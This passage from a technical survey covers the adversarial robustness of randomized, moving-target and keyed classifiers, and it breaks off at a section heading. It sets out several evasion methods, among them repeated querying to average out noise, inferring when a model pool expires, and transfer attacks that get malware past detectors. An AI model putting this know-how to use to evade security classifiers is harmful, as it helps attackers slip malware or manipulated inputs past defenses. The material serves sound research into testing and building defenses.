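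So randomizing can beat each of the options it mixes, and a deterministic rule built from the same options can match it. That rule may be lopsided, as it is here, and it must run the classifier on both rotations, while the random choice needs only one run. The theorems of Pinot's and Gnecco-Heredia's groups can't both hold for the same game, so their assumptions must differ, for example about which classifiers the defender may choose from. The threshold argument also requires that there be only two classes, because with more classes one number no longer determines the answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for turning a classifier that adds noise to its input into a deterministic one while retaining its performance.

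The theorems assume that the defender can find the best classifier of each kind, so they don't determine which kind will be more robust among networks trained in practice.

### Noise against query attacks

Fresh noise has a more practical use against attackers who can see only the system's answers. Suppose a change tried by Square Attack lowers the margin between the true class and its closest rival by 0.02, and the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin it reports. The difference between two noisy margins then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the attacker correctly recognizes the change as an improvement only 56% of the time.

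The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the results of repeated queries. Making the error of the comparison half as large as the change takes 200 queries per candidate, so 1,000 candidates require 200,000 queries. An attacker who tolerates more mistakes needs fewer. Noise increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't make the attack impossible, so noise is most useful together with a query limit. This fits PubDef's results, in which noise restored most of the accuracy that the defense had lost to Square Attack. Noise would have slowed the recovery of AI-Guardian's mask in the same way.

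Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing hinders attackers who can make only a few queries. They add that an attacker may be able to identify the preprocessing from the system's outputs and then average over it offline, unless its distribution changes over time.

Attackers also try to evade detectors for spam, intrusions and malware. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomized both the training and the use of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found that this made them harder to evade on intrusion and spam data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates attackers who probe a randomized detector. The noise misled attackers who trusted every answer, but those who sent each probe several times and discarded the ones with inconsistent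 answers raised the paper's measure of attack success by 16.7%.

The noise also makes a defense hard to test. Query attacks are a standard way to find out whether a defense merely hides its gradients, but if one fails against a noisy system, the evaluator can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the attack needed more queries. Lucas and colleagues suggest running the same attack on a deterministic version of the system, where a much higher success rate would suggest that the original attack needed more queries. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that BaRT's designers ran no black-box attacks.

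## Does switching models over time or between devices help?

A defender who has several models for the same task can keep changing which one an attacker faces. This is called a moving target defense, a term from network security, where a computer may keep changing its address so that attack traffic misses it. Some systems pick a model at random for every query, as in the random ensemble of encrypted transformers. Others replace their whole set of models from time to time, or put a different model on each device.

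### What changes, and how often

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) trains several networks of different types for one task and picks one at random for each incoming image. *Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar random choice within a single network. It trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights, keeps the lower layers of each copy as parallel "channels", and trains one shared set of upper layers on top. Each image passes through one randomly chosen channel.

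Morphence uses a pool of models and, after a fixed number of queries, replaces it with a new pool prepared in advance. As Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete describe in *Morphence-2.0* (2022), the defender builds each pool by copying a trained base model, adding random noise to each copy's weights, and retraining the copies on differently transformed images. Some copies also get adversarial training. The most confident copy answers each query. The second version adds a detector that sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained copies.

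*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) presents fMTD, a defense for driver-assistance systems and similar devices. Manufacturers usually ship the same model in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, study its model, and then attack all the others. With fMTD, each car makes noisy copies of the factory model and retrains them when its computer is idle. The copies vote on each image, and the system treats strong disagreement as a sign of an attack.

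*The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2019) and *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describe two related defenses that build a key into the model at the factory.

| Defense | What is secret | When it changes | Cost of a new secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDeep | Which network answers | Every query | A random draw |
| Block switching | Which channel is active | Every query | A random draw |
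| Morphence | The current pool of models | After a set number of queries | Training a new pool |
| fMTD | The retrained models on one device | When the device has idle time | Retraining on the device |
| Taboo Trap | Limits on activity inside the network | Between product versions | Retraining at the factory |
| Sitatapatra | Similar limits, plus random scaling factors | Between product families | Retraining at the factory |

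The secret in the first two rows is fresh randomness, which passes both tests for legitimacy but is very short. A choice among nine channels provides about 3.2 bits, so an attacker who knows the models can consider every possibility. The other secrets are much longer and take considerable work to replace.

### The switching game

Suppose a defender has two models, A and B, and an attacker has two attacks, a and b. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds (the numbers are invented).

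| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attack b | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A defender who always uses B concedes 0.8, and one who always uses A concedes 0.9. If the defender instead uses A with probability p, attack a succeeds with probability

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,

and attack b with probability

0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

Both attacks succeed with probability 0.55 when p = 5/12. The defender can publish these odds, as in the game about hiding whether a model is defended.

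If the attacker also has an attack c, designed for both models at once, that succeeds with probability 0.7 on each, then the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee is 0.7, however it mixes the models. Switching then lowers the attacker's success rate by 0.10 instead of 0.25, and it wouldn't lower it at all if c succeeded with probability 0.8 on both models. The gain from switching depends on attacks failing to transfer from one model to the other, so an evaluation that doesn't include a search for attacks like c can badly overstate that gain.

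These probabilities are for a single try. An attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one try to succeed, as Lucas and colleagues pointed out for randomized defenses in general.

### MTDeep and block switching under test

Sengupta and colleagues played this game with three networks that classify handwritten digits: a convolutional network, a simpler multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network. They attacked each with FGSM, which takes a single large gradient step, and let it change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the error rates.

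| Network that answers | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

The best single model is the convolutional network, which the most damaging of the three attacks fools 88.4% of the time. The best mix uses the recurrent network for about two thirds of the queries and the convolutional one for most of the rest, which lowers the error rate to about 71%, whichever attack the attacker picks. That is a substantial gain, but the error rate is still high, and Sengupta and colleagues say they don't mean the defense to be used alone.

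The ImageNet test used six public networks and universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a particular network on most images. Switching between networks kept accuracy at 42%, compared with about 20% for most of the networks on their own. Computing a separate perturbation for each image would have taken too long, so the test used this rather weak attack instead.

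The probability of choosing each network also matters. In a third test, with adversarially trained digit networks, the payoffs that Sengupta and colleagues report imply an error rate of 23% for a defender who chooses uniformly at random, 20% for one who always uses the convolutional network, and about 16% for one who uses the best mix.

Their attacker knows the networks and the switching odds. But most of the attacks were generated from a single network, and none averaged over all of them, so the tests don't include a serious attempt at attack c. Song and colleagues make the same objection, writing that with only three to six known models, an attacker may well find one image that fools them all.

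Block switching seems much stronger at first. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that tries to produce a chosen wrong label. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22.2% with five channels and 12.1% with nine. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 78.31% to 78.17%. The same attack succeeded 93.3% of the time against stochastic activation pruning, the defense that turns off random neurons.

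The attack ran on the switching model, so each of its 100 steps used the gradient of whichever channel was active. Wang and colleagues describe no averaging over the channels. They found that gradients from different channels point in widely different directions, which they take as a sign of strength, but this also makes the gradient from one random channel a poor guide to the others. An attacker with the weights could compute all nine channels' gradients at each step and average them exactly. The 12.1% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who had access to the whole pool but used only one channel per step.

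### Why averaging can fail too

The usual way to attack a randomized defense is expectation over transformation, which targets the average loss. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found that this attack can fail badly when the system chooses among a few separate models.

Suppose an image consists of two values, both 0, and the attacker may move it a distance of 1. Model 1 errs when the first value exceeds 0.8, and model 2 errs when the second value does. Moving to (1, 0) fools model 1 and moving to (0, 1) fools model 2, so if the system picks a model with equal odds, either move works half the time. But an attacker who follows the average gradient changes both values equally and ends at about (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither model. An evaluator who used only this attack would record 100% accuracy, although accuracy under the best attack is 50%.

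Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works directly on the system's expected accuracy:

1. Go through the models in order, starting with the one the system uses most.
2. Treat the model's decision boundary near the image as flat, and find the shortest way across it.
3. Add enough of that direction to the current change to fool this model as well, then scale the result back to the permitted step size.
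4. Keep the result only if the expected accuracy over all models does not rise.
5. Repeat the whole procedure from the new image.

For linear models with two classes, ARC provably fools at least one model whenever a permitted change can do so, a guarantee that averaging lacks.

They tried ARC on the method of Pinot and colleagues, whose randomized classifier had seemed clearly better than adversarial training. That classifier combines an adversarially trained model with a second model trained on adversarial examples of the first. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a pair of small networks kept 61.1% accuracy under averaged PGD but only 40.7% under ARC, less than the 45.7% that the first model kept alone. The pair also did worse than its first model with every other architecture and dataset they tested. Giving PGD ten random restarts made the pair look slightly better, at 62.95%, because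 a higher average loss need not mean more errors.

The first model's own result should have raised doubts about the 61.1%. The system used that model about 90% of the time. An attacker who ignored the second model and ran PGD only on the first would have left the first 45.7% accurate. Even if the second model then got every image right, the system's accuracy would be at most

0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100% = 51.1%.

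A test by Dbouk and Shanbhag is also relevant to attack c. It used three public models that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each model was right on about 87% of the adversarial examples computed on the others, so attacks rarely transferred. When the system chose among the models with equal odds, accuracy fell to 43.36% under averaged PGD and 14.88% under ARC. If no change could fool more than one model at a time, accuracy could not have fallen below 67%. Evidently, changes that fool several models at once can be common even when attacks on one model seldom transfer to another.

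### When a random choice does help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing at random between two models beats using the better one. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each model. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but no single change fools both. Random choice helps if and only if

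R > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best odds are then 50:50, and the attacker's success rate is

(η₁ + η₂ − R) / 2.

On an image counted in R, the attacker targets whichever model the system uses more often, so unequal odds only help the attacker. On every other image, the attacker's chance of success changes linearly with the odds. As the defender shifts the odds from one model to the other, the attacker's overall success rate can switch between rising and falling only at 50:50, so odds such as 9:1 can't be the unique best choice.

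For example, if an attacker can fool the models on 50% and 55% of images and R is 10%, choosing between the models at random lowers the attacker's success rate from 50% to 47.5%. If R is only 3%, the defender should always use the first model. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that making R large is very difficult in practice because adversarial examples transfer between models.

The theorem also changes which odds are best in the switching game. Odds of 5:7 were best because the attacker had to use the same attack on every image. If the attacker can choose between a and b for each image, the defender's only sensible options are equal odds or a single model. Attack a succeeds with probability 0.6 against equal odds, so the attacker is guaranteed a success rate of at least 0.6, even without attack c.

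Random ensembles may still be worth using to save computation, since only one small model runs for each query. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained some that were about as robust as adversarially trained models and larger fixed ensembles, with a fraction of the computation.

### Four moving targets in malware detection

Aside from the work on random pairs, most of these results come from the defenses' own designers. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) provides an independent comparison of MTDeep, Morphence, StratDef, and DeepMTD, which has the same basic design as fMTD. Like MTDeep, StratDef draws a model for each query, but it gives more weight to choosing models of different kinds. For comparison, the study also tested a single adversarially trained network and two voting systems, one that follows the majority and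 one that labels a file malware if any of its models does.

The detectors took as input a list of each program's features, such as the permissions it requests or the system functions it calls. Two of the datasets, DREBIN and AndroZoo, contain Android apps, and the third, SLEIPNIR, contains Windows programs. Attackers could add and remove features in the Android apps as long as the apps were expected to still work, but could only add features to the Windows programs. The attackers saw only the output labels, "malware" and "benign", and didn't know that they were attacking a moving target defense.

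The transfer attack used a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine as surrogates. One attacker trained them on the target's outputs for about 1,500 programs, while another had the target's training data. Each attacker submitted an adversarial program only if it fooled at least three of the four surrogates. Rashid and Such compared this attack with two older strategies, one that uses a single neural network and one that uses several.

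In the query attack, the attacker copied features from benign programs into the malware until the detector classified it as benign. Attackers without the training data picked the features at random, while those with the data started with the features most common in benign programs.

| Evasion rate (%) | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer without training data, average over strategies | 56 | 12.9 | 50.3 |
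| Transfer without training data, highest | 96.3 | 42.3 | 96.1 |
| Query attack with random features, average | 72 | 69 | 90.3 |
| Query attack with common features first, average | 84.6 | 91 | 79.6 |

The four-surrogate strategy had the highest transfer rates. Those rates count only programs that had already fooled enough surrogates, so they don't measure how often the attacker could make such a program. The query attack defeated most defenses within 100 to 150 queries. Having the training data helped query attackers on two of the datasets, but on AndroZoo their average success rate was lower with it than without.

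The defenses varied widely in effectiveness. StratDef let through fewer than 1% of the transferred programs on AndroZoo, and Morphence about 1% on SLEIPNIR, but query attacks got past both. MTDeep and DeepMTD did poorly throughout, and in some cases the moving targets were no better than the single adversarially trained network. The voting system in which any one model could raise an alarm resisted many attacks, but it raised too many false alarms to be practical.

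Rashid and Such then submitted each successful program 100 times. Against every defense except StratDef, it got through every time, so most of the defenses were hardly changing between submissions. MTDeep had calculated that its best strategy was to use one model for everything, which is a possible outcome of the switching game. DeepMTD makes new models only when idle, and its answers hardly varied. The results for these two defenses are therefore weak evidence of how well real switching would work. Even StratDef let successful programs through again 95% of the time on DREBIN, in the transfer test without training data, and about 53% on SLEIPNIR.

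Morphence replaces its pool of models over time, but an attacker can find out when. Rashid and Such submitted one program up to 10,000 times and inferred from when the answer changed that the pool expired after about 1,000 queries. An attack that needs 100 queries can easily finish within that period. Replacing the pool much more often would require much more training, since a service that answers ten queries a second already uses up 1,000 in less than two minutes and must have another trained pool ready by then.

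Replacing the pool of models also helps little if the old attack works on the new pool. Amich and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one base model usually share many weaknesses, so they retrain each copy on different images. They report that Morphence-2.0 resists three gradient attacks and one query attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than a fixed adversarially trained model does. But the pool-generation method is public, so a demanding test would let the attacker generate their own pools and look for images that fool most of them, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders.

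Rashid and Such still think moving-target defenses could work for malware detection. They advise designers to make the answers vary in practice and to combine different types of model, not just several neural networks. Changes should follow a clock or a random draw, because an attacker can influence a schedule that depends on user queries. They also advise designers to assume that settings such as the query budget will leak, which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to the schedule. They recommend watching for suspicious series of queries as well, since switching alone does not reveal an ongoing attack.

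### A different model on each device

A manufacturer that gives devices different models has the more modest aim of keeping an attack on one device from working on the others. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot experiment with the security camera in a bank vault but can buy a cheaper camera from the same maker. If both cameras contain the same model, images that fool the cheaper one will fool the one in the vault. With different models, the attack might work only on the camera that the attacker bought.

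For fMTD, Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the factory model but not the retrained copies in any given car. Adversarial examples computed on the factory model fooled a retrained copy 7% to 17% of the time. If five copies each erred independently 17% of the time, a majority would be wrong less than 4% of the time. But copies of one factory model are unlikely to err independently, and an attacker who knows the retraining procedure can make their own copies and attack them together. Song and colleagues consider theft of a car's own copies a minor concern, because a thief with physical access could do worse things to the car.

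Retraining from the factory model takes as little as a quarter of the computing needed to train from scratch, so a car can do it without sending data to the manufacturer. Running several copies on every image is slow, but stopping as soon as enough of them agree makes it up to five times faster.

In the Taboo Trap defense, the manufacturer trains the network so that ordinary images rarely or never push certain internal values past chosen limits. The device raises an alarm when an image does. The key determines which values have limits and what those limits are. Shumailov and colleagues suggest using one key for a mass-market product and another for its industrial version.

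The simplest version of the trap only compares values with thresholds, so it needs almost no extra computation. It caught most images from crude attacks that make large changes. With a standard network on CIFAR-10, it also caught 94% of the PGD images that fooled the classifier, but at most 5% of those made by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The attacks came from a standard software library and were not designed to avoid detection. Shumailov and colleagues say that careful iterative attacks can break the defense, and they recommend it only as a low-computation protection against attacks that also require little computation.

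### Sitatapatra's key

Sitatapatra builds its key into the model in two ways. One part of the key is a polynomial with a threshold, such as

2x² + 3x + 5 < 6,

where x is a value inside the network. During training, the manufacturer penalizes values that break the rule. On the device, a broken rule sets off the alarm. The other part of the key seeds a random number generator, which draws scaling factors between 0 and 1 for the network's internal channels. Training has to adapt to these factors, and the hope is that models with different factors end up with different weaknesses. The additions increase the computing needed for each answer by 0.6% to 7.5%.

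A polynomial's coefficients can take any number of values, but many of the resulting keys are nearly equivalent. If x cannot be negative, as with the output of a ReLU neuron, the rule above requires x to stay below about 0.28. Changing 3x to 4x lowers the limit to about 0.22. Shumailov and colleagues found that adversarial images made for the 4x key worked almost as well on a model with the 3x key. The rule 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3 is a more distinct key because it allows values up to about 10.9.

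They tested transfer by computing attacks on a model with one key and submitting the images to a model with a quite different key. These are results for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked model (%) | Accuracy of the model with the other key (%) | Alarms on the second model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 7.43 | 60.94 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 3.75 | 77.27 | 7.63 |
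| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 2.73 | 20.55 | 95.50 |
| FGSM, changes of up to 0.15 | 11.51 | 24.01 | 93.02 |

Attacks that make large changes transfer well but usually set off the alarm. PGD makes smaller changes, which transfer less often but almost never trigger it. The second model classifies 93.58% of ordinary images correctly, and PGD makes it misclassify about a third of those, almost always without detection. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, PGD images from one key reduced the other model's accuracy to 41.90%, and the alarm caught fewer than 2% of them. Shumailov and colleagues write that they detect more than 95% of all adversarial images on ResNet18, but their results support this only for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

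The attacker in these tests had one model with one key. An attacker could instead buy devices from several product families, or train models with made-up keys, and craft adversarial examples against all of them at once. The experiments on random ensembles suggest that these examples might transfer much better.

Different keys can also help a manufacturer trace an attack, because adversarial images computed on one model carry signs of its key. Shumailov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 5,000 adversarial images to identify which of four models had produced each one, then tested it on 10,000 others. For FGSM images, its overall score was 0.72, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. When it attributed an image to one of the two most distinctive keys, it was right about 90% of the time. With three kinds of attack mixed, the overall score fell to 0.40, and the classifier correctly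 identified fewer than 30% of the images from those two keys.

This identifies an individual device only if no other device has the same key. Shumailov and colleagues think a separate key for every cheap camera would be impractical, since each key needs its own training run. They propose one key for each bank and, in the mass market, one for each of perhaps several dozen product families, as some makers of pay-television cards do. Tracing in the mass market would therefore identify a product family, not a buyer.

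Sitatapatra's designers also concede that its keys do not protect a device from its owner. Anyone who can submit images to a Sitatapatra device and see its outputs can use standard methods to fool it. This attacker wins the security game for keyed classifiers without learning the key. Sitatapatra is meant to stop an attacker who has one device from fooling another that uses a different key.

Success in that contest depends more on the transfer rate than on the number of keys. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cameras in 40 equal families, and an attacker finds an image that fools one family. If it fools each of the other cameras with probability 0.35, roughly the PGD result above, it will fool about 366,000 cameras on average. With 400 families, the figure is still about 352,000. With 40 families and a transfer rate of 0.05, it falls to about 74,000.

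## Can a secret key ever give provable robustness?

The keyed defenses described so far are supported only by experiments, and most lost much of their reported robustness under better attacks. Cryptographers instead try to prove that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. A secret key can give this kind of guarantee to at least one program that answers yes-or-no questions under attack, although that program doesn't classify images.

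### How a key protects a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set. It always returns "yes" for a member of the set, and returns "yes" for anything else with probability at most ε. Allowing these false positives saves memory. A set of n elements needs only about n · log₂(1/ε) bits, so a million email addresses with ε = 1/1000 take about 10 bits each, however long the addresses are.

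A Bloom filter's usual guarantee applies to a question fixed in advance, with the probability taken over the random choices made when building the filter. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the example of a mail service that keeps its trusted senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can open a few accounts, write to their own inbox, see which messages get through, and use the results to try to predict many other addresses that the filter wrongly trusts.

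They define security by a game:

1. The attacker chooses the set S.
2. The defender builds the filter, using random choices that the attacker can't see.
3. The attacker sends up to t queries, choosing each in the light of earlier answers.
4. The attacker names a new element x*, neither in S nor among the queries, and wins if the filter answers "yes".

The defense uses a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed rearrangement P_K of all possible inputs. Without the key K, no efficient attacker can distinguish P_K from a truly random rearrangement by querying it. Cryptographers believe the AES cipher has this property. The defender chooses K at random, applies P_K to every member of S, and stores the results in an ordinary filter B. For a query x, the system returns B(P_K(x)).

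Naor and Yogev prove that if pseudorandom permutations exist, this turns any Bloom filter with m bits and error ε into one with m + λ bits, where λ is the length of the key. However many queries an efficient attacker sends, its probability of winning the game against the new filter is at most ε plus a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key grows. With AES, the key takes 16 bytes.

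The proof has two steps. The first replaces P_K with a truly random permutation. The attacker has never queried x*, so the permutation sends it to a fresh random point, and the attacker learns nothing about that point from earlier answers. This is equivalent to the defender drawing the point before building B, so the ordinary guarantee applies and the attacker wins with probability at most ε.

The second step compares this with the real system. Suppose ε is 1% but some attacker wins 3% of the time against P_K. Someone could then test whether an unknown permutation is P_K or truly random by building a filter with it and measuring how often the attacker wins. A rate of 3%, rather than at most 1%, shows that it is P_K. The attacker would therefore have broken the pseudorandom permutation, which contradicts the assumption.

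Only K has to stay secret. The guarantee holds even if the attacker reads the rest of the filter's memory, and after a leak the defender can draw a new key and rebuild the filter from the original list. The key's secrecy is necessary because an attacker who had both the key and the memory could test candidates offline and would find a false positive after about 1/ε of them.

The proof shows that the attacker can't learn, but lucky guesses are still possible, so the rules exclude elements that the attacker has already queried. Without this exclusion, an attacker making 1,000 queries at ε = 1/1000 would find a false positive about 63% of the time by guessing alone.

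A pseudorandom function, which may send two inputs to the same output, works almost as well as a permutation. It adds n/u to the error, where u is the number of possible inputs, because a nonmember may collide with a member.

Naor and Yogev also prove that some hardness of this kind is necessary. If there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an efficient attacker can break every Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory. For an ordinary filter, the attacker queries random elements and then finds a set and random choices that would have produced the same answers. A filter built from these agrees with the real one almost everywhere, so the attacker can use it as a surrogate. The result extends to filters that randomize their answers or change their memory after every query, so fresh randomness and moving targets can't replace the hard problem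 here.

A defender who limits the number of queries doesn't need the hard problem. Naor and Yogev construct a filter that withstands t queries even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but the memory it needs grows in proportion to t.

### Why the same method fails for images

A Bloom filter works just as well when P_K scatters its inputs, because it never has to treat similar addresses alike. An image classifier, however, has to label photographs that were not in its training data, and to do so it relies on similar photographs usually having the same label.

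Suppose a defender applies P_K to every image before training. The following argument, which is not a published theorem, suggests that the secret key can't give the defender provable robustness.

If the training method doesn't use K, the classifier can't generalize. Under a truly random permutation, a new photograph would be mapped to a random point unrelated to the training images, and the classifier could only guess, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It can't do noticeably better under P_K. If it could, anyone could distinguish P_K from a random permutation by training a classifier on its outputs and checking the accuracy.

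If the classifier instead uses K to undo the scrambling, it regains its accuracy, but the system then computes

f(P_K⁻¹(P_K(x))) = f(x).

This is the original classifier with all its adversarial examples.

The argument covers only complete scrambling, whereas real keyed defenses preserve some similarity. Shuffling all the pixels of an image preserves the distance between any two images, yet it lowered accuracy on ordinary images to about 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. This drop fits the argument, but the networks' reliance on neighbouring pixels may explain it just as well. LINAC stayed accurate on ordinary images, but attackers without its key cut that accuracy by more than half. Neither result rules out a transformation that preserves enough similarity for the classifier to work but too little for an attacker to exploit.

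### Signing the input instead of scrambling it

A designer can avoid this conflict by leaving the image unchanged and attaching the cryptography to it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* to find out whether any learning task has adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find.

They used digital signatures. The holder of a private signing key can compute a short signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message.

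The construction starts from any task with a classifier h that misclassifies a share α of ordinary inputs and is easy to fool. In the new task, each example has three parts: the original input x, a signature σ for x, and the verification key, written in an error-correcting code so it can be recovered even if some bits flip. Whoever produces an example generates a new signing key and verification key for it. The new classifier recovers the verification key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input.

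An attacker who changes x needs a new signature, which requires the signing key. An attacker who substitutes their own verification key has to change more bits of the code than the rules allow. Finding a second valid signature for the same x doesn't help because the label stays the same.

Only the source of the data therefore holds a secret, so the defender can publish the entire classifier. Garg and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, even if it can query the classifier and obtain more examples. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge the signature and do at least as well as it would against h alone.

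As an invented example, suppose x is a black-and-white digit of 784 bits, the signature has 512 bits, and the coded key has 20,000 bits and can be recovered after up to 2,000 flips. An efficient attacker who can flip any 2,000 bits gains practically nothing. If flipping 20 pixels is enough to fool h, an attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most 532 flips, 20 in the digit and 512 in the signature.

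The task is artificial, because the protection has nothing to do with recognizing digits. With 2,000 flips, an attacker could replace the entire digit with a different one, and the classifier would reject the image. The protection also depends on counting changes to the key toward the size of the attack. A malware author isn't bound by that limit and could sign a new program with a new pair of keys, and the classifier would accept the program. A camera that signed its pictures wouldn't help against a manipulated road sign either, since it would also sign pictures of the manipulated sign.

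Ordinary signatures require only that one-way functions exist, but the very short ones in this construction require functions that take exponential time to reverse. The classifier must also be allowed to reject inputs. For classifiers that must always give a label, Garg and colleagues built a second task with two labels, where efficient attackers almost never succeed and attackers with unlimited computing power raise the error rate to about one half. This second construction repeats the signature so many times that an attacker can't change every copy, but unlike the first, it can't start from an arbitrary task.

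They also prove a converse for tasks whose examples a computer can generate efficiently. If attackers with unlimited computing power do noticeably better than efficient ones against some classifier, there are problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. They leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can benefit from computational hardness.

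### What the theorems on prime rounding cover

Kaul and colleagues offer theorems about detecting manipulated images. Their detector's secret key is the set of bits that decide whether to round each pixel value down or up to a prime. The detector looks up the training images closest to the query image twice, once by the features that a neural network computes and once by the rounded pixel values. It then uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to measure how differently the two groups are arranged. An attack should move an image far in feature space but only slightly in the space of rounded pixel values, which changes the measured difference.

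One set of proofs shows that rounding a single pixel removes any change below a certain size, and that if larger changes are allowed, at least one of them alters the rounded value. Both results hold for either value of the secret bit, so they don't depend on secrecy.

The main theorem states that, with high probability, the mismatches of a clean image and its adversarial version differ by at least

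τ = max(τ_adv, τ_clean, 0).

If τ is positive and the detector estimates the mismatch accurately enough, a simple threshold separates the two cases without error. But τ can be zero, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. The detector uses eight neighbours for its local comparison, for which the formulas in the paper imply

τ_adv ≤ ½γ² − 3.5(U_Z + U_P)².

Here γ is a gap between the distances to nearer and farther neighbours in the feature space. U_Z and U_P are upper bounds on how far a clean image's neighbours lie from it in the two spaces.

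Kaul and colleagues illustrate the theorem with γ = 3.567, in which case τ_adv can be positive only if U_Z + U_P is below 1.35. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.35 between two images amounts to about six brightness steps per pixel value, and different photographs are usually much farther apart. This rough calculation suggests that τ_adv is zero or negative for most photographs. The other term, τ_clean, covers the opposite case, where the clean image has the larger mismatch, and is subject to a similar bound.

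The proofs use the key much like the ordinary guarantee for Bloom filters does. For a fixed image and a fixed set of training images, the bounds hold for most keys. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses the image after learning something about the key, and the proofs do not rely on the hardness of any computational problem. They also cover only local neighbourhoods, whereas the real detector feeds six measurements, three of them global, into a trained classifier.

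Resistance to adaptive attackers is therefore a measured result, not a proven one. The attacker in these tests knows everything except the fixed secret bits and looks for an x' that maximizes

L(f(x'), y) − λ · E_b[ C(x', x; b) ].

The first term rewards a wrong label. In the second, C measures how far the attack has moved the image from the original x in both spaces, averaged over guessed keys b, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. This is expectation over transformation, with keys as the random values. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three benchmarks of small images, compared with 97.8% for ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The attack never queries the keyed detector, and it draws its guesses about the key from a distribution fixed in advance.

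Another of their experiments suggests that the key hardly matters. They varied the rounding from three decimals to eight, and average detection accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7%. At four decimals, different keys already give almost the same picture, and at eight, the values they give a pixel differ by less than a thousandth of a brightness step. The detector's success probably comes from comparing pixels with features, in which case the defender could publish the bits.

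### What a proof for images would need

A proof of robustness for keyed image classifiers would first need a defined family of keys, a published distribution over them, and good accuracy under nearly all of them. Pixel shuffling meets these conditions, but AI-Guardian does not, since its users were told only to try different patterns.

The family of keyed classifiers also limits what secrecy can achieve. Suppose an image x has label y, and more than half of the keys give the right answer for every perturbed image x' the attacker is permitted to use. The defender could then run the classifier under many keys, return the majority answer and publish everything. This vote would be robust without any secret, much as randomized smoothing is, so keeping one key secret could only save computation. Similarly, the key in a Bloom filter only saves memory, since storing the whole list would remove all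 false positives.

If the condition fails, some permitted x' fools at least half of the keys. An attacker who finds x' succeeds at least half the time without querying the system, and can search for it offline using keys they generate themselves. Only the difficulty of that search could protect the image. Since the search involves nothing secret, the difficulty would have to come from the public part of the system, as it does in the signature construction.

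Even where the vote would be robust, the proof must still bound W(q), the attacker's success rate after q queries against the single secret key. An attacker querying a Bloom filter with a pseudorandom permutation learns almost nothing about the next element from each answer. But a classifier's answers on similar images are related, and Square Attack exploits this. The game for keyed classifiers also lets the attacker submit an image that already succeeded as a query, so the bound must include queries that succeed by luck.

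The last requirement is a reduction, an efficient procedure that uses any attacker who beats the bound to solve a problem believed to be hard. The reduction does not need a mathematical description of photographs. Garg and colleagues took the classifier h and its error rate as given and proved only what their signatures added. They also point out that when a computer can efficiently generate the examples and train the classifier, anyone who claims a break can demonstrate it by winning the game. None of the keyed image defenses in the earlier sections has such a reduction.

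## Do deployed systems keep their secrets, and should research assume that they do?

Operators who have no proof that a key protects their classifier usually try to keep the whole model private. How well that works depends largely on where the model runs. A company doesn't hand over the weights when it answers queries from its own servers, but if it builds the model into a phone or an antivirus program, every customer gets a copy, and some will try to reverse-engineer it.

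### Three secrets that came out

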